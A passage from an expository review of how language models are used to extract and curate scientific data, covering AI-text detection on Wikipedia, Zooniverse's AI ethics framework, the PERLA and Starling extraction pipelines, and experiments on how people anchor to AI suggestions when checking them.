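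Detectors are also the main source of estimates of how much AI text there is. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of articles written before the release of ChatGPT's underlying model. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles. About one percentage point of this could be false alarms, but the detectors will also have missed some AI text, so they present their results as a lower bound. In Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (5.8%) from the organisation's own programmes. These contributors had training and supervision, so their rate may differ from that of Wikipedia as a whole.

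None of these figures is an error rate. Detectors respond to style, so they flag accurate text written by models and miss false text written by people. The counts also can't show whether the guideline has worked, because models, detectors and editors' habits have all changed since March 2026, and there is no version of English Wikipedia without the guideline to compare against.

AI Cleanup's first step is almost useless for structured databases, because the entry "50 μM" looks the same whether a curator read it in the paper or a model invented it. Checking the source still works, and so does checking the same contributor's other entries. The second check could be especially productive in a database, because a model that has misread one unit may have made the same mistake in other entries from papers with the same notation.

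Checking a citation has its own limit, because the source may also be AI-generated. The French technology news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A volunteer who compared a Wikipedia article with a source from one of these sites might find that they matched perfectly.

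### AI on volunteer platforms

Wikipedia's editors worry mainly about model-written text that other editors add. On Zooniverse, which hosts Snapshot Serengeti and many similar projects, researchers add the models themselves. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform's projects have used machine learning. Some use it to remove blank pictures before volunteers see them. Others train a model on volunteers' answers so that it can take over the task, or ask volunteers to correct a model's classifications.

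Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework*, which took effect in September 2026, is mostly about disclosure. It requires teams to state on a project's home page whether the project uses AI, and to explain elsewhere on the site how and why. The explanation has to be specific, and Zooniverse gives "we will use the resulting data to train a model" as an example of too little detail. Teams should label the tasks that involve AI so that volunteers can avoid them. They should also be able to say who is responsible for the quality of the data, which techniques they use and at what stage, and what the research would look like without AI. Zooniverse does not require older projects to update their pages.

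Two of the recommendations address errors that occurred in earlier experiments. Zooniverse advises teams that use a model to prepare their data to describe how they measure the model's quality. This matters most when the model removes pictures, because volunteers can't restore one they never see. Zooniverse also advises teams to keep the context, so that someone who checks a machine's reading of one handwritten word has a link to the whole page. Burger and colleagues suggested much the same for their workers.

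Zooniverse does not set a minimum accuracy or specify how teams should test their models. A project can follow every recommendation and still have poor data, although its volunteers and users would be better able to find out. The framework also warns against giving models all the easy tasks. New volunteers learn on easy pictures, and a project with only hard ones left may attract fewer people who can handle them.

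On iNaturalist, people post photographs of wild plants and animals for others to identify. An image-recognition model offers users a list of likely species, and other users can then agree with the chosen name or propose another. If the first user accepts the model's suggestion and a second agrees without examining the picture closely, the record has two votes for a name that came only from the model. A high rate of agreement on iNaturalist is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same rate in Snapshot Serengeti, where each volunteer chose from a menu without a suggested answer. To measure accuracy, experts have to identify a random sample of the photographs without seeing the existing names.

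### When a human answer comes from a model

Zooniverse tells volunteers not to use tools such as ChatGPT to classify unless a project explicitly allows it, since researchers come to the platform for human input. Burgess and Blickhan report that very few people said they had used such tools to classify, in a survey with more than 1,400 responses. This is only mildly reassuring because Zooniverse sent the survey to its whole mailing list and respondents chose whether to answer. Most of them disapproved of the practice or accepted it only for very specific tasks, and anyone who did it regularly had reason not to respond or not to admit it.

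Paid annotators have more reason to use a model secretly. Someone who earns six cents a task can finish more of them by pasting each one into a chatbot, and the employer sees only the answers. Take five independent workers who are each right 80% of the time on yes-no questions, and suppose that some of them begin to copy the same model:

| Workers who copy the model | Majority correct if the model is 80% accurate | Majority correct if the model is 95% accurate |
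|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Two of five | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Three of five | 80.0% | 95.0% |

Copying from a model that is no better than the workers raises agreement but lowers accuracy. If the model is much better, the answers improve and the employer may not object, but once three workers copy, the model's answer wins every vote. Workers' answers would be less alike if they used different models, though Kohli's results suggest that they would still share many errors.

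The usual safeguards test whether workers are competent, so workers who copy a good model's answers can pass them. Burger and colleagues admitted only workers who had an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier jobs and answered at least four of five test questions correctly. A worker who is right 80% of the time passes such a test about 74% of the time, while one who copies a model that is right 95% of the time passes 98% of the time. The test would therefore favour people who use the model over equally honest and careful people who don't. Control items mixed into the work have the same effect if the employer gives more weight to workers who do well on them.

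Matching mistakes are a better sign that workers shared a source, though they mean little on yes-no questions, where any two wrong answers are the same. If three workers give the same unusual wrong number or ontology term, they probably used the same source. They may still have honestly misread a smudged page, so the employer should look for a pattern across many items before accusing anyone.

Secret copying does the most harm when researchers use the workers' answers to evaluate a model, because comparing a model with human curators is only informative if the humans did the reading themselves. If three of the five workers copied the model under test, the majority vote matches the model on every item, and the model scores 100% against an apparently human gold standard, whatever its real accuracy.

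## AI extraction compared with human curation

Two projects from 2026, one building a database of solar cells and the other building six biomedical datasets, compared language models with human curators on a large scale. Both reported that the models were at least as accurate, but in both projects the people who judged the models relied on material the models had supplied.

### How PERLA extracts data on solar cells

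Perovskites are crystals that absorb light well enough to make efficient solar cells. The Perovskite Database was a collective effort to record these cells, and it covers papers up to 2021. Its contributors read about 15,000 papers and entered roughly 100 details for each of 42,400 devices, such as the material in each layer and the device's efficiency. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, describe an automated successor called PERLA, which has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 papers. It works in five steps:

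1. A program scans journals' feeds for papers on perovskite solar cells, discards reviews and simulations, and looks for a free copy of each remaining paper. Over 106 days it went through 91,387 papers, of which 311 were relevant and 75 were free to read.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, reads the paper and fills in a fixed form for each device. It doesn't read figures or supplementary files.
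3. A program converts all the values to standard units.
4. The program searches the paper for each number the model returned and deletes any number it can't find.
5. It then checks whether the numbers for each device are physically consistent.

No human reviews the entries that pass before PERLA publishes them. The first step loses some data because it excludes any paper that mentions a simulation method in its title or abstract, even if the paper also reports experiments.

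The search in step 4 allows for different ways of writing a number. If the model returns an efficiency of 21.3%, the program accepts "21.3", "21.30", "0.213" or the rounded "21%". The search should remove most invented values, but an invented 21.3% could pass if the paper mentioned a humidity of 21%. Like EnzyExtract's filter, the search also can't detect when a real number is assigned to the wrong device. And it would delete correct values that the model had calculated or read off a graph if they don't appear in the text.

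The physical check can detect some of the mix-ups between devices. A solar cell's power conversion efficiency (PCE) is the share of the incoming light's power that it turns into electricity. Researchers can calculate it from three other measurements: the current per unit area when the terminals are connected directly (Jsc), the voltage when no current flows (Voc), and the fill factor (FF), which is the cell's maximum power as a percentage of Jsc × Voc. If Pin is the power of the incoming light per unit area, then

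PCE = Jsc × Voc × FF / Pin.

Laboratories normally test cells under light of 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. Suppose a device has a Jsc of 24.0 milliamps per square centimetre, a Voc of 1.10 volts and a fill factor of 78%. Its efficiency should be 24.0 × 1.10 × 78 / 100, or 20.6%. If the model copies a voltage of 1.15 volts from the next device in the paper, the calculation gives 21.5% instead of the reported 20.6%. PERLA discards an entry when the two figures differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would discard this one.

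A voltage of 1.11 would give 20.8% and pass. An entry in which all four numbers came from the neighbouring device would also pass, because the numbers would be consistent with each other. The check also doesn't cover the other details in the record, such as the materials and the thickness of each layer.

Checks like this are possible only where the values in a record depend on one another. Many enzyme papers report Km, the enzyme's turnover rate and the ratio of the two, so a Km that is a thousand times too high would not fit the printed ratio.

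### Testing PERLA against experts

For comparison, thirteen perovskite researchers annotated 68 papers by correcting and completing entries that an early version of the pipeline had filled in. They reached full consensus in only 13% of cases. Many disagreements were about which numbers belonged together, since a single paragraph might give the voltage of one device and the efficiency of another.

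Shabih and colleagues take the 13% rate of full consensus as a sign that manual extraction is inconsistent, and contrast it with the best models' precision of above 90%. But the two figures may measure very different things. The test papers described about five devices each, with four main measurements per device, or about 20 numbers per paper. If two annotators independently agreed on each number 90% of the time, they would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time. So if full consensus meant matching on a whole paper, 13% would be compatible with individual values as reliable as PERLA's.

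The gold standard came from 30 papers. For 15 of them, at least two experts had entered the same number of devices with identical values for all four measurements. The lead author corrected these entries where necessary, then annotated another 15 papers alone. The developers used 10 of the 30 papers to refine their instructions to the model and tested it on the other 20, which described 101 devices. Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models had a precision above 90% in every broad category of data. Precision was lower for some individual fields. Claude Sonnet 4's was 77% for the band gap, which determines the colours of light a crystal can absorb.

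This procedure favoured the model in several ways. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, so two experts may have agreed on an entry because both left the early pipeline's mistake in place. The later pipeline would then score a point for repeating the mistake. Papers on which two experts agreed completely are also likely to be easier than average. Finally, one person settled all the answers, so an expert who followed a different but reasonable convention lost marks. The developers had adjusted the model's instructions using papers that the same person had annotated.

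The precision figure also covers only fields that both the model and the gold standard had filled in, so values the model supplied for fields left blank in the gold standard didn't count as errors.

PERLA's recall was much lower than its precision because its developers prioritised accuracy over completeness. Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of the efficiencies but only 51% of the voltages and 13% of the layer thicknesses. The low recall for voltages also weakens the physical check, which needs all four measurements.

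### Why 99.6% and 82.2% are not accuracy rates

Shabih and colleagues also ran the physical check on both databases. Of the 40,640 manual entries, 82.2% passed, compared with 99.6% of the 4,279 automated ones. PERLA had already discarded entries that failed this check, so its pass rate was bound to be close to 100%. Most of the 0.4% that still failed had the wrong light intensity. Deleting the failed entries from the manual database would raise its pass rate to 100% too. A fair comparison would use PERLA's entries before filtering, but the published pass rate covers only those that remained.

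The manual entries that failed were not all wrong, either. Contributors often recorded averages over several devices, and the averages need not satisfy the equation exactly. Some papers take the current and voltage from separate measurements, which may differ slightly. Other entries do contain copying errors. The check is still useful for the manual database because it picks out about 7,200 entries that someone should compare with the papers.

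### How Starling extracts and judges records

The second comparison comes from *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Their system, Starling, takes a request in ordinary language, such as finding every molecule with a reported ability to enter the brain, and builds a dataset from a collection of 22.5 million biomedical papers. It produced about 6.3 million records for six requests, at roughly a tenth of a cent per record.

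Reading every paper for every request would cost too much, so one model first labels the genes, molecules, diseases and other entities that each paragraph mentions. A planning model uses these labels to design searches. Other models read samples of the results and near misses, and the planner revises the searches until about 80% of the results and no more than 15% of the near misses are relevant. The planner also decides which fields the records should have. An extraction model then reads the matching passages a few paragraphs at a time and writes the records, attaching a supporting passage to each.

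Because the extraction model never sees the whole paper, it can easily attribute a result to the wrong molecule. A separate model, the judge, therefore checks whether each record fits the request, whether the supporting passage is faithful to the paper, whether the passage is about the named molecule, whether the main value is right, and whether the other details are right. Starling keeps a record only if it passes all five checks. The judge is a small model that the developers trained to reproduce the verdicts of a larger one, GPT-5.4.

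Six people tested the judge on 50 records from each of two datasets. On the records all six reviewed, the judge agreed with people 95.8% of the time for one dataset and 92.0% for the other, while the people agreed with one another 95.1% and 90.6% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the judge is as consistent with people as people are with each other.

But nearly all the records were good, so high agreement was easy to reach. The reviewers passed 97.3% of the records in the first dataset. Two people who each passed a random 97.3% would agree on 94.7%, so the reviewers' 95.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.07. The kappa for the second dataset is about 0.17. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge, or the people, can recognise a bad record. A sample with planted errors would have been more informative.

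### The audit of four curated datasets

Jones and colleagues then used Starling to audit four manually curated datasets that researchers use to train and test predictors. Two of them, BBB_Martins and B3DB, record whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps many substances in the blood from entering the brain. Bioavailability_Ma records whether enough of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream, and LD50_Zhu records the dose that kills half of a group of test animals.

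The audit covered molecules for which Starling had at least three records. If most of Starling's records agreed with the curated label, the auditors presumed that the label was correct. If most disagreed, or if the lethal doses differed by more than a factor of about three, a person read Starling's supporting documents and decided which side was right:

| Dataset | Dataset's error rate | Starling's error rate | Molecules reviewed | Dataset wrong | Starling wrong | Unclear |
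|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3DB | 19.7% | 1.8% | 316 | 214 | 20 | 78 |
| BBB_Martins | 16.5% | 1.7% | 138 | 98 | 10 | 30 |
| Bioavailability_Ma | 7.3% | 0% | 34 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| LD50_Zhu | 5.5% | 1.5% | 95 | 37 | 10 | 48 |

The error rates are shares of all the molecules with at least three records, including those that nobody reviewed. (The verdicts for B3DB add up to 312, four short of the number reviewed.)

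Some of the curated labels are wrong. BBB_Martins lists thiopental and levodopa as unable to enter the brain, although both work there, thiopental as an anaesthetic and levodopa as the standard drug for Parkinson's disease. A pharmacologist could correct these errors without reading any of Starling's passages.

Assuming that labels are accurate when they agree matters much more for Starling's error rate than for the datasets'. The audit included 1,086 molecules from B3DB, and nobody reviewed 770 of them. If 5% of those 770 labels were wrong in both B3DB and Starling, B3DB's error rate would rise from 19.7% to 23.3%, while Starling's would triple, from 1.8% to 5.4%. The gap would stay the same because shared errors add equally to both rates.

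Two other weaknesses could change the gap. The reviewers relied on documents that Starling had found, so they may have agreed with it where a wider search would have found contrary evidence. For B3DB, the two sides would come out equal only if the reviewers had been wrong in about 97 of the 214 cases, which seems unlikely. The unclear cases are a bigger problem for lethal doses. If Starling were wrong in all 48, it would have 58 errors against 37 for LD50_Zhu. Under the same worst-case assumption, the other three datasets would still have more errors than Starling.

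The audit also compares different kinds of label. Starling's label is the majority of three or more records, often from many papers, so the 1.8% doesn't apply to single records or to molecules with only one or two. When two larger models checked individual records that the judge had kept, they rejected between 0.6% and 7.8%, depending on the dataset and the model. The audit counted a curated label as wrong if it contradicted the literature as a whole, whereas Keseler's validators compared each entry only with the paper it cited. An unusual result that a curator had copied accurately would therefore count as an error in this audit but not in theirs.

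There is good evidence that these datasets contain many wrong labels, but much weaker evidence for Starling's error rate. To measure both error rates, reviewers would need a random sample of molecules, including those where the labels agree. They would also have to find the papers themselves and judge each label without knowing its source.

### What the new data did for predictors

Jones and colleagues trained a model called MiniMol to predict three of these properties from a molecule's structure. They trained it once on curated data alone and once with Starling's records added, then tested it on both curated labels and labels from Starling:

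| Property and measure | Curated test, before → after | Starling test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bioavailability (higher is better) | 0.692 → 0.779 | 0.768 → 0.821 |
| Entry into the brain (higher is better) | 0.916 → 0.909 | 0.768 → 0.890 |
| Lethal dose, average error (lower is better) | 0.602 → 0.575 | 0.650 → 0.641 |

For the first two properties, the score is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The error for lethal doses is on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 0.602 to 0.575 means a typical prediction was off by a factor of about 3.8 instead of 4.0.

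The large gain in predicting bioavailability on the curated test is the best evidence here that the new records are useful, because people supplied the test labels. Gains on Starling's own test are weaker evidence, since a predictor can improve there by learning patterns peculiar to Starling's labels. The slight drop on the curated test of entry into the brain is hard to interpret, because if about one in six of its labels, which come from BBB_Martins, is wrong, a predictor could become more accurate and still score lower.

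Some of the improvement came from molecules that the curated data covered poorly, such as levodopa and others that transport proteins carry into the brain. On these transported molecules, the predictor trained only on curated data scored 0.443, slightly worse than guessing. With Starling's records it scored 0.693, although the test labels again came from Starling.

None of these results separates the effect of the new data's quality from that of its quantity. Shabih and colleagues controlled for quantity in a similar experiment by training predictors on equal numbers of solar cells, taken either from papers up to 2018 or from all years, and testing them on devices from 2022 to 2025. Using all years cut the average error by 29% for efficiency and 33% for the band gap, and adding more old data did not eliminate the difference. So recent data helped because it covered the newer materials. The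 test values presumably came from PERLA, since the manual database stops in 2021, so the experiment can't show how accurate those values were.

### The mistakes models make, and which ones people share

Three other studies from 2026 examine extraction errors more closely. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, used models to extract details from old reports of animal studies at the drug companies Bayer and Roche. They distinguish between using the wrong passage and misreading the right one. When the software dropped a report's title page, the model gave a wrong laboratory name, taken from a section that didn't contain the correct one. In other cases it had the right passage but read "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" as meaning that the animals' supplier was called Mauritius.

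People make both kinds of mistake. The EcoCyc curator used the wrong passage, trusting a confusing summary and missing the figure that contradicted it. Bayer's older database contained many wrong dates for the first dose, probably because the systems that supplied them defined the start of an experiment differently. Compared with fresh manual curation of 205 reports, that database had an average precision of 92.1% and an average recall of 81.8%. Combining it with the model's answers raised these to 97.9% and 99.8%, although the team had refined the model's instructions on the same reports. On 39 reports not used for refinement, the combined data had a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 99.1%. The scoring was fairly generous, since "oral" counted as correct where the curator had written "oral gavage" (dosing through a tube).

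Models also wrongly combine values from different samples. In *From Papers to Property Tables*, Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026) extracted data from 30 papers on how metals break apart after a high-speed impact. In one graph, the markers for two experiments overlapped, and the model assigned one experiment's result to the other. PERLA's experts had the same difficulty with paragraphs that described several devices, so a second human reader cannot be relied on to fix such errors.

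The model was least accurate on values it read from graphs, at 83.5%, compared with 94.9% for values in text and tables and 92.0% for values it calculated from others. In one case it misread the small print on an axis as 10⁵ instead of 10⁶, which made every value from that graph ten times too small. Like reading μ as m, this is a mistake a tired curator could also make. Rameshbabu and colleagues use known physical relationships to flag suspicious values. In metals, for example, one type of sound wave normally travels at 50–60% of the speed of another, so a ratio of 5% would suggest a misplaced decimal point. The normal range is too wide for this check to reveal an error of a few per cent.

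A record can also omit the conditions needed to interpret its value. In Starling's data, the way an animal received a substance explained on average 56% of the variation in lethal doses reported for the same molecule. If records omit whether the dose was swallowed or injected, two correct values can seem to contradict each other. Human curators have left out conditions on a much larger scale, often by design, because datasets such as BBB_Martins allow only one label per molecule.

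Sometimes the conditions are missing from the paper itself. *LitCurate* (Shakya, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of how minerals deep in the Earth compress under pressure. Scientists estimate a mineral's stiffness by fitting an equation to measurements, and the result depends partly on which equation they choose. Of the database's 1,334 entries, 463 don't identify the equation, and 431 of those are values that a paper had quoted from earlier work, usually without giving the equation.

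Quoted values cause another problem by making one measurement look like several. LitCurate labels them, and they account for 742 of its entries, more than half. Starling takes each paper's claims at face value, regardless of their source. If three papers repeat the result of one old experiment, Starling's majority may consist of that one result counted three times.

Invented values were uncommon in these studies, although they are the mistake people most associate with language models. Rameshbabu and colleagues told their model never to invent data and to leave missing values blank, and they found almost no fabricated values. A subtler version of this mistake occurs when a model answers a question that the document doesn't address. Many of Bayer's reports don't mention how the animals were anaesthetised, and the precision for that field was only 32.5%. Roche's model sometimes reported the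 drug used to kill the animals as the anaesthetic. Searching the report for the drug's name would not catch this error, because the name is there. Curators rarely make up a value, but they can make a similar error when they copy an earlier record and forget to delete a condition that doesn't apply to the new one.

Omissions are common among both people and models. Shakya and colleagues tested four models on 50 papers in which an expert had found 220 records:

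| Model | Records found | Extra records, as a share of the 220 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol High | 95.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91.8% | 7.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.6% | 1.4% |

The three larger models found a greater share than the 71–72% that Camon's and Wiegers's curators found, but those curators had to interpret biology experiments, while LitCurate's models mostly had to copy numbers from text and tables. The model that found the most records also produced the most extra ones, so the people who run a database have to decide whether missed records or extra ones are worse.

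These figures assume that the model has the paper. LitCurate used Claude Fable 5 to build its final database, which included only 37 (74%) of 50 papers known to contain suitable data. If the model extracted 89.1% of the records from those 37 papers, the database would contain about 66% of the records it should. Of the 13 missing papers, the screening models wrongly rejected three, and another was dropped because the search service had no abstract for it. The other nine never appeared in the search results, which were limited to the first 50 papers for each query and three-year period. Checking the database entries more carefully would not have recovered any of the 13 papers, but keeping more search results might have recovered some of the nine.

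## Experiments on people checking AI suggestions

The experts who tested PERLA corrected entries that a model had already filled in, and the people who judged Starling read documents that Starling had found. Both results depend on whether people notice a model's mistake when its answer is on the screen. Psychologists call it anchoring when people stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Some experiments have found strong anchoring to a program's suggestions, while others have found that people worked faster and gave slightly better answers with them.

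### Labelling conversations with a model's help

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara paid 410 people to label extracts from community discussions. The main set was 200 extracts, each about a paragraph long, from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "basing decisions on data", and could apply several or none. Most people labelled 20 extracts, and five people labelled each extract. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

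One group worked without help. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed below the extract as suggested tags. A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth had an answer form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. Other groups worked with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, or with extracts from discussions in Boston.

The suggestions did not save time. People without help took an average of 54 seconds per extract, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds and those with Llama's took 91. Part of the difference may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested their understanding.

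They also adopted most of what the model proposed. This table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators chose too:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting the suggestions on the form produced the highest share of unanimous answers (38%). Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

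The labels as a whole also shifted. The majority applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 extracts without help and to 19 with GPT-4's list below the extract. A health department would conclude from the first set of labels that data rarely influenced people's decisions about vaccination, but the second set would suggest that data mattered as much as wanting life to get back to normal.

This doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task required interpretation, and even people working alone often disagreed, so some of the 15 extra labels may have been reasonable and overlooked by those working alone. The annotators were also not specialists in the subject, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be more willing to reject a suggestion.

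### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often have people correct a model's answers and then use the corrected set as a gold standard. Schroeder and colleagues tested how this affects the model's score by comparing the same labels from each model with two sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

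The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose a model extracts 100 Km values and gets 80 right. A reviewer checks them against the papers, corrects 5 of the 20 wrong values and overlooks the other 15. If the corrected list becomes the gold standard, the model matches it on 95 values and scores 95%.

Suppose a second model extracts the same values and gets 90 right, including 13 of the 15 that the reviewer overlooked. Those 13 correct values count as errors because they differ from the gold standard. If the second model's ten mistakes are all different from the first model's, it scores 77%, 18 points below the first model, even though it is more accurate.

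If reviewers catch a share *d* of a model's errors and add none of their own, the model's measured error rate is *d* times its true error rate. In the example, *d* is 25%, so a true rate of 20% is measured as 5%. Less careful reviewers make the model look better, and reviewers who approve everything produce a measured error rate of zero. Dividing the measured rate by *d* gives the true rate, so it is worth using planted errors to measure *d*.

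A gold standard made with one model's help may also favour other models that make similar choices. Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (0.62) than with those of people working alone (0.44).

### Older experiments with pre-filled answers

Language researchers were pre-filling annotations long before they had large language models. According to Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, the creators of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of tagged English text, found in 1993 that tagging each word's part of speech by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags and produced about 50% more errors.

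To find out how good a tagging program had to be, Fort and Sagot trained eight versions, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and had two people correct the output. With the best version, the time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5 for one annotator and from 11.5 to 2.5 for the other. A version trained on only 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved about as much time.

The effect on accuracy depended on the person and the program:

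| Annotator | Program's accuracy | Annotator's accuracy alone | With the program's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator benefited from both programs. The more accurate one did worse with the poor program, and left errors so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when they tagged by hand.

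Judging by these figures, both annotators removed about three-quarters of the poor program's errors, assuming the programs did as well on these sentences as on the whole test set. The more accurate annotator removed only about half of the good program's errors, and the other removed about a fifth. Perhaps they relaxed because the tags were usually right, or perhaps the good program's errors were harder to spot. These estimates are very uncertain because each comparison covered only 25 sentences, in which the good program would have made fewer than 20 errors.

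The program's tags also changed the kind of error people made. The more accurate annotator made scattered mistakes when working alone, but with the best program's tags more often marked a past participle as an adjective, a mistake the program often made. Two people correcting the same tags could both leave that mistake in place, and agreement between the two annotators did rise, from 0.947 to 0.983 on a scale corrected for chance.

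Suggestions saved time in other projects. For *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked details in pathology reports that could identify patients. Pre-filled marks made the work faster, with little difference in quality. Fort and Sagot also describe an experiment from 2008 in which curators recorded protein interactions. Perfect suggestions cut the curators' time by more than a third and improved their recall. More realistic suggestions, with some errors, cut the time by slightly less than a quarter.

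Curators at neXtProt, a database of human proteins, received much worse suggestions. Britan, Cusin and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating annotation of articles via automated approaches*, evaluated neXtA5, a program that reads abstracts and proposes terms for the biological processes and diseases connected with a protein. Curators could click to see the abstract with the source sentence highlighted. Four experienced curators rejected 65% of the proposed process terms and 75% of the disease terms. Many of the rejected terms were too vague to be useful, such as "signaling", and others came from ambiguous abbreviations.

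The curators were willing to reject suggestions, though this doesn't show how many bad ones they accepted. The larger risk was that they would leave out terms the program hadn't suggested. Curators read a sample of abstracts without its suggestions to see what it had missed. The program had proposed only 36% of the process terms and 68% of the disease terms that at least one curator identified, so someone who only accepted or rejected its proposals would have left out most of the processes.

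### When people correct the model

A more recent experiment is closer to how a database would use a language model today. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by versions of Claude, with a person verifying the results, to extraction done entirely by people. It covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, extracted for six systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question.

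The AI-assisted data had errors in 9.0% of items, compared with 11.0% for the human-only data. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If the reviewers were anchored to Claude's answers, the anchoring didn't make the final data worse than ordinary human extraction. But a low final error rate can result from careful checking or from Claude making few mistakes, so we can't infer from it what share of Claude's errors the reviewers caught.

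Several differences between the tasks help explain why the results of these experiments vary so much. One is whether the reviewer can look up the answer. If Claude extracts the number of patients in a trial, the reviewer can find the number in the paper. An annotator who wonders whether a speaker is "basing decisions on data" has nothing similar to check, and a plausible suggestion may sway them.

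More accurate suggestions leave fewer errors to catch, but they also give people less reason to check. *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, found that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. The final data can still improve when people check less. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch three-quarters of its errors, 5% of the values remain wrong. If a better model is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers catch only a quarter, 3% remain wrong. But in the second case review removes only one percentage point of error, and the database depends almost entirely on the model.

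Expertise helps, but much less than one might expect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the experimenters made 12 wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
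|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters chose an unusually high error rate and built up trust first, so these figures may not apply to hospitals. Still, a specialist's approval of a suggestion may not reflect independent judgement.

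Having the source on the screen does not prevent anchoring, since the radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them and Schroeder's annotators could read the whole extract. In curation, a highlighted passage saves the reviewer from searching a long paper, but it can create false confidence. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of source passages that software displayed beside a model's answers. One remarked that passages felt more trustworthy when they contained keywords from the question and answer. But a sentence that gives a Km for the wrong form of an enzyme would contain those keywords too. Because the participants only rated usefulness, the study doesn't show whether the passages helped them find errors.

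### Planted errors

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many planted errors curators or systematic reviewers find in AI-extracted records. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in extracted data but asked a model to find them, and it missed most of them.

The closest experiment with people comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address these errors, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

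Curators might do better than the physicians because checking entries is their main task and they can compare each entry with a paper. The physicians had to recognise errors while answering messages, relying partly on their medical knowledge. The experiment had only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, too few to estimate precise detection rates for each kind of error. Still, most of these reviewers had the relevant expertise and missed most of the errors.

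Reviewers can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human reviewers cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

Gartlehner's results support the same conclusion. The AI-assisted data had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 89.4%, so nearly all the entries that people approved were correct, but about one in ten of the items that should have been included was missing or captured incorrectly. Human-only extraction had the same weakness, with a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 86.5%. Missed items were the most common error in both.

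Reviewers who check AI-extracted data have many omissions to find. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* classified 164 extraction errors by OpenAI's o3-mini. In 83 of them, the model left out information that was in the source, and in 14 it invented information. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was to report a detail as "not specified" when the paper specified it.

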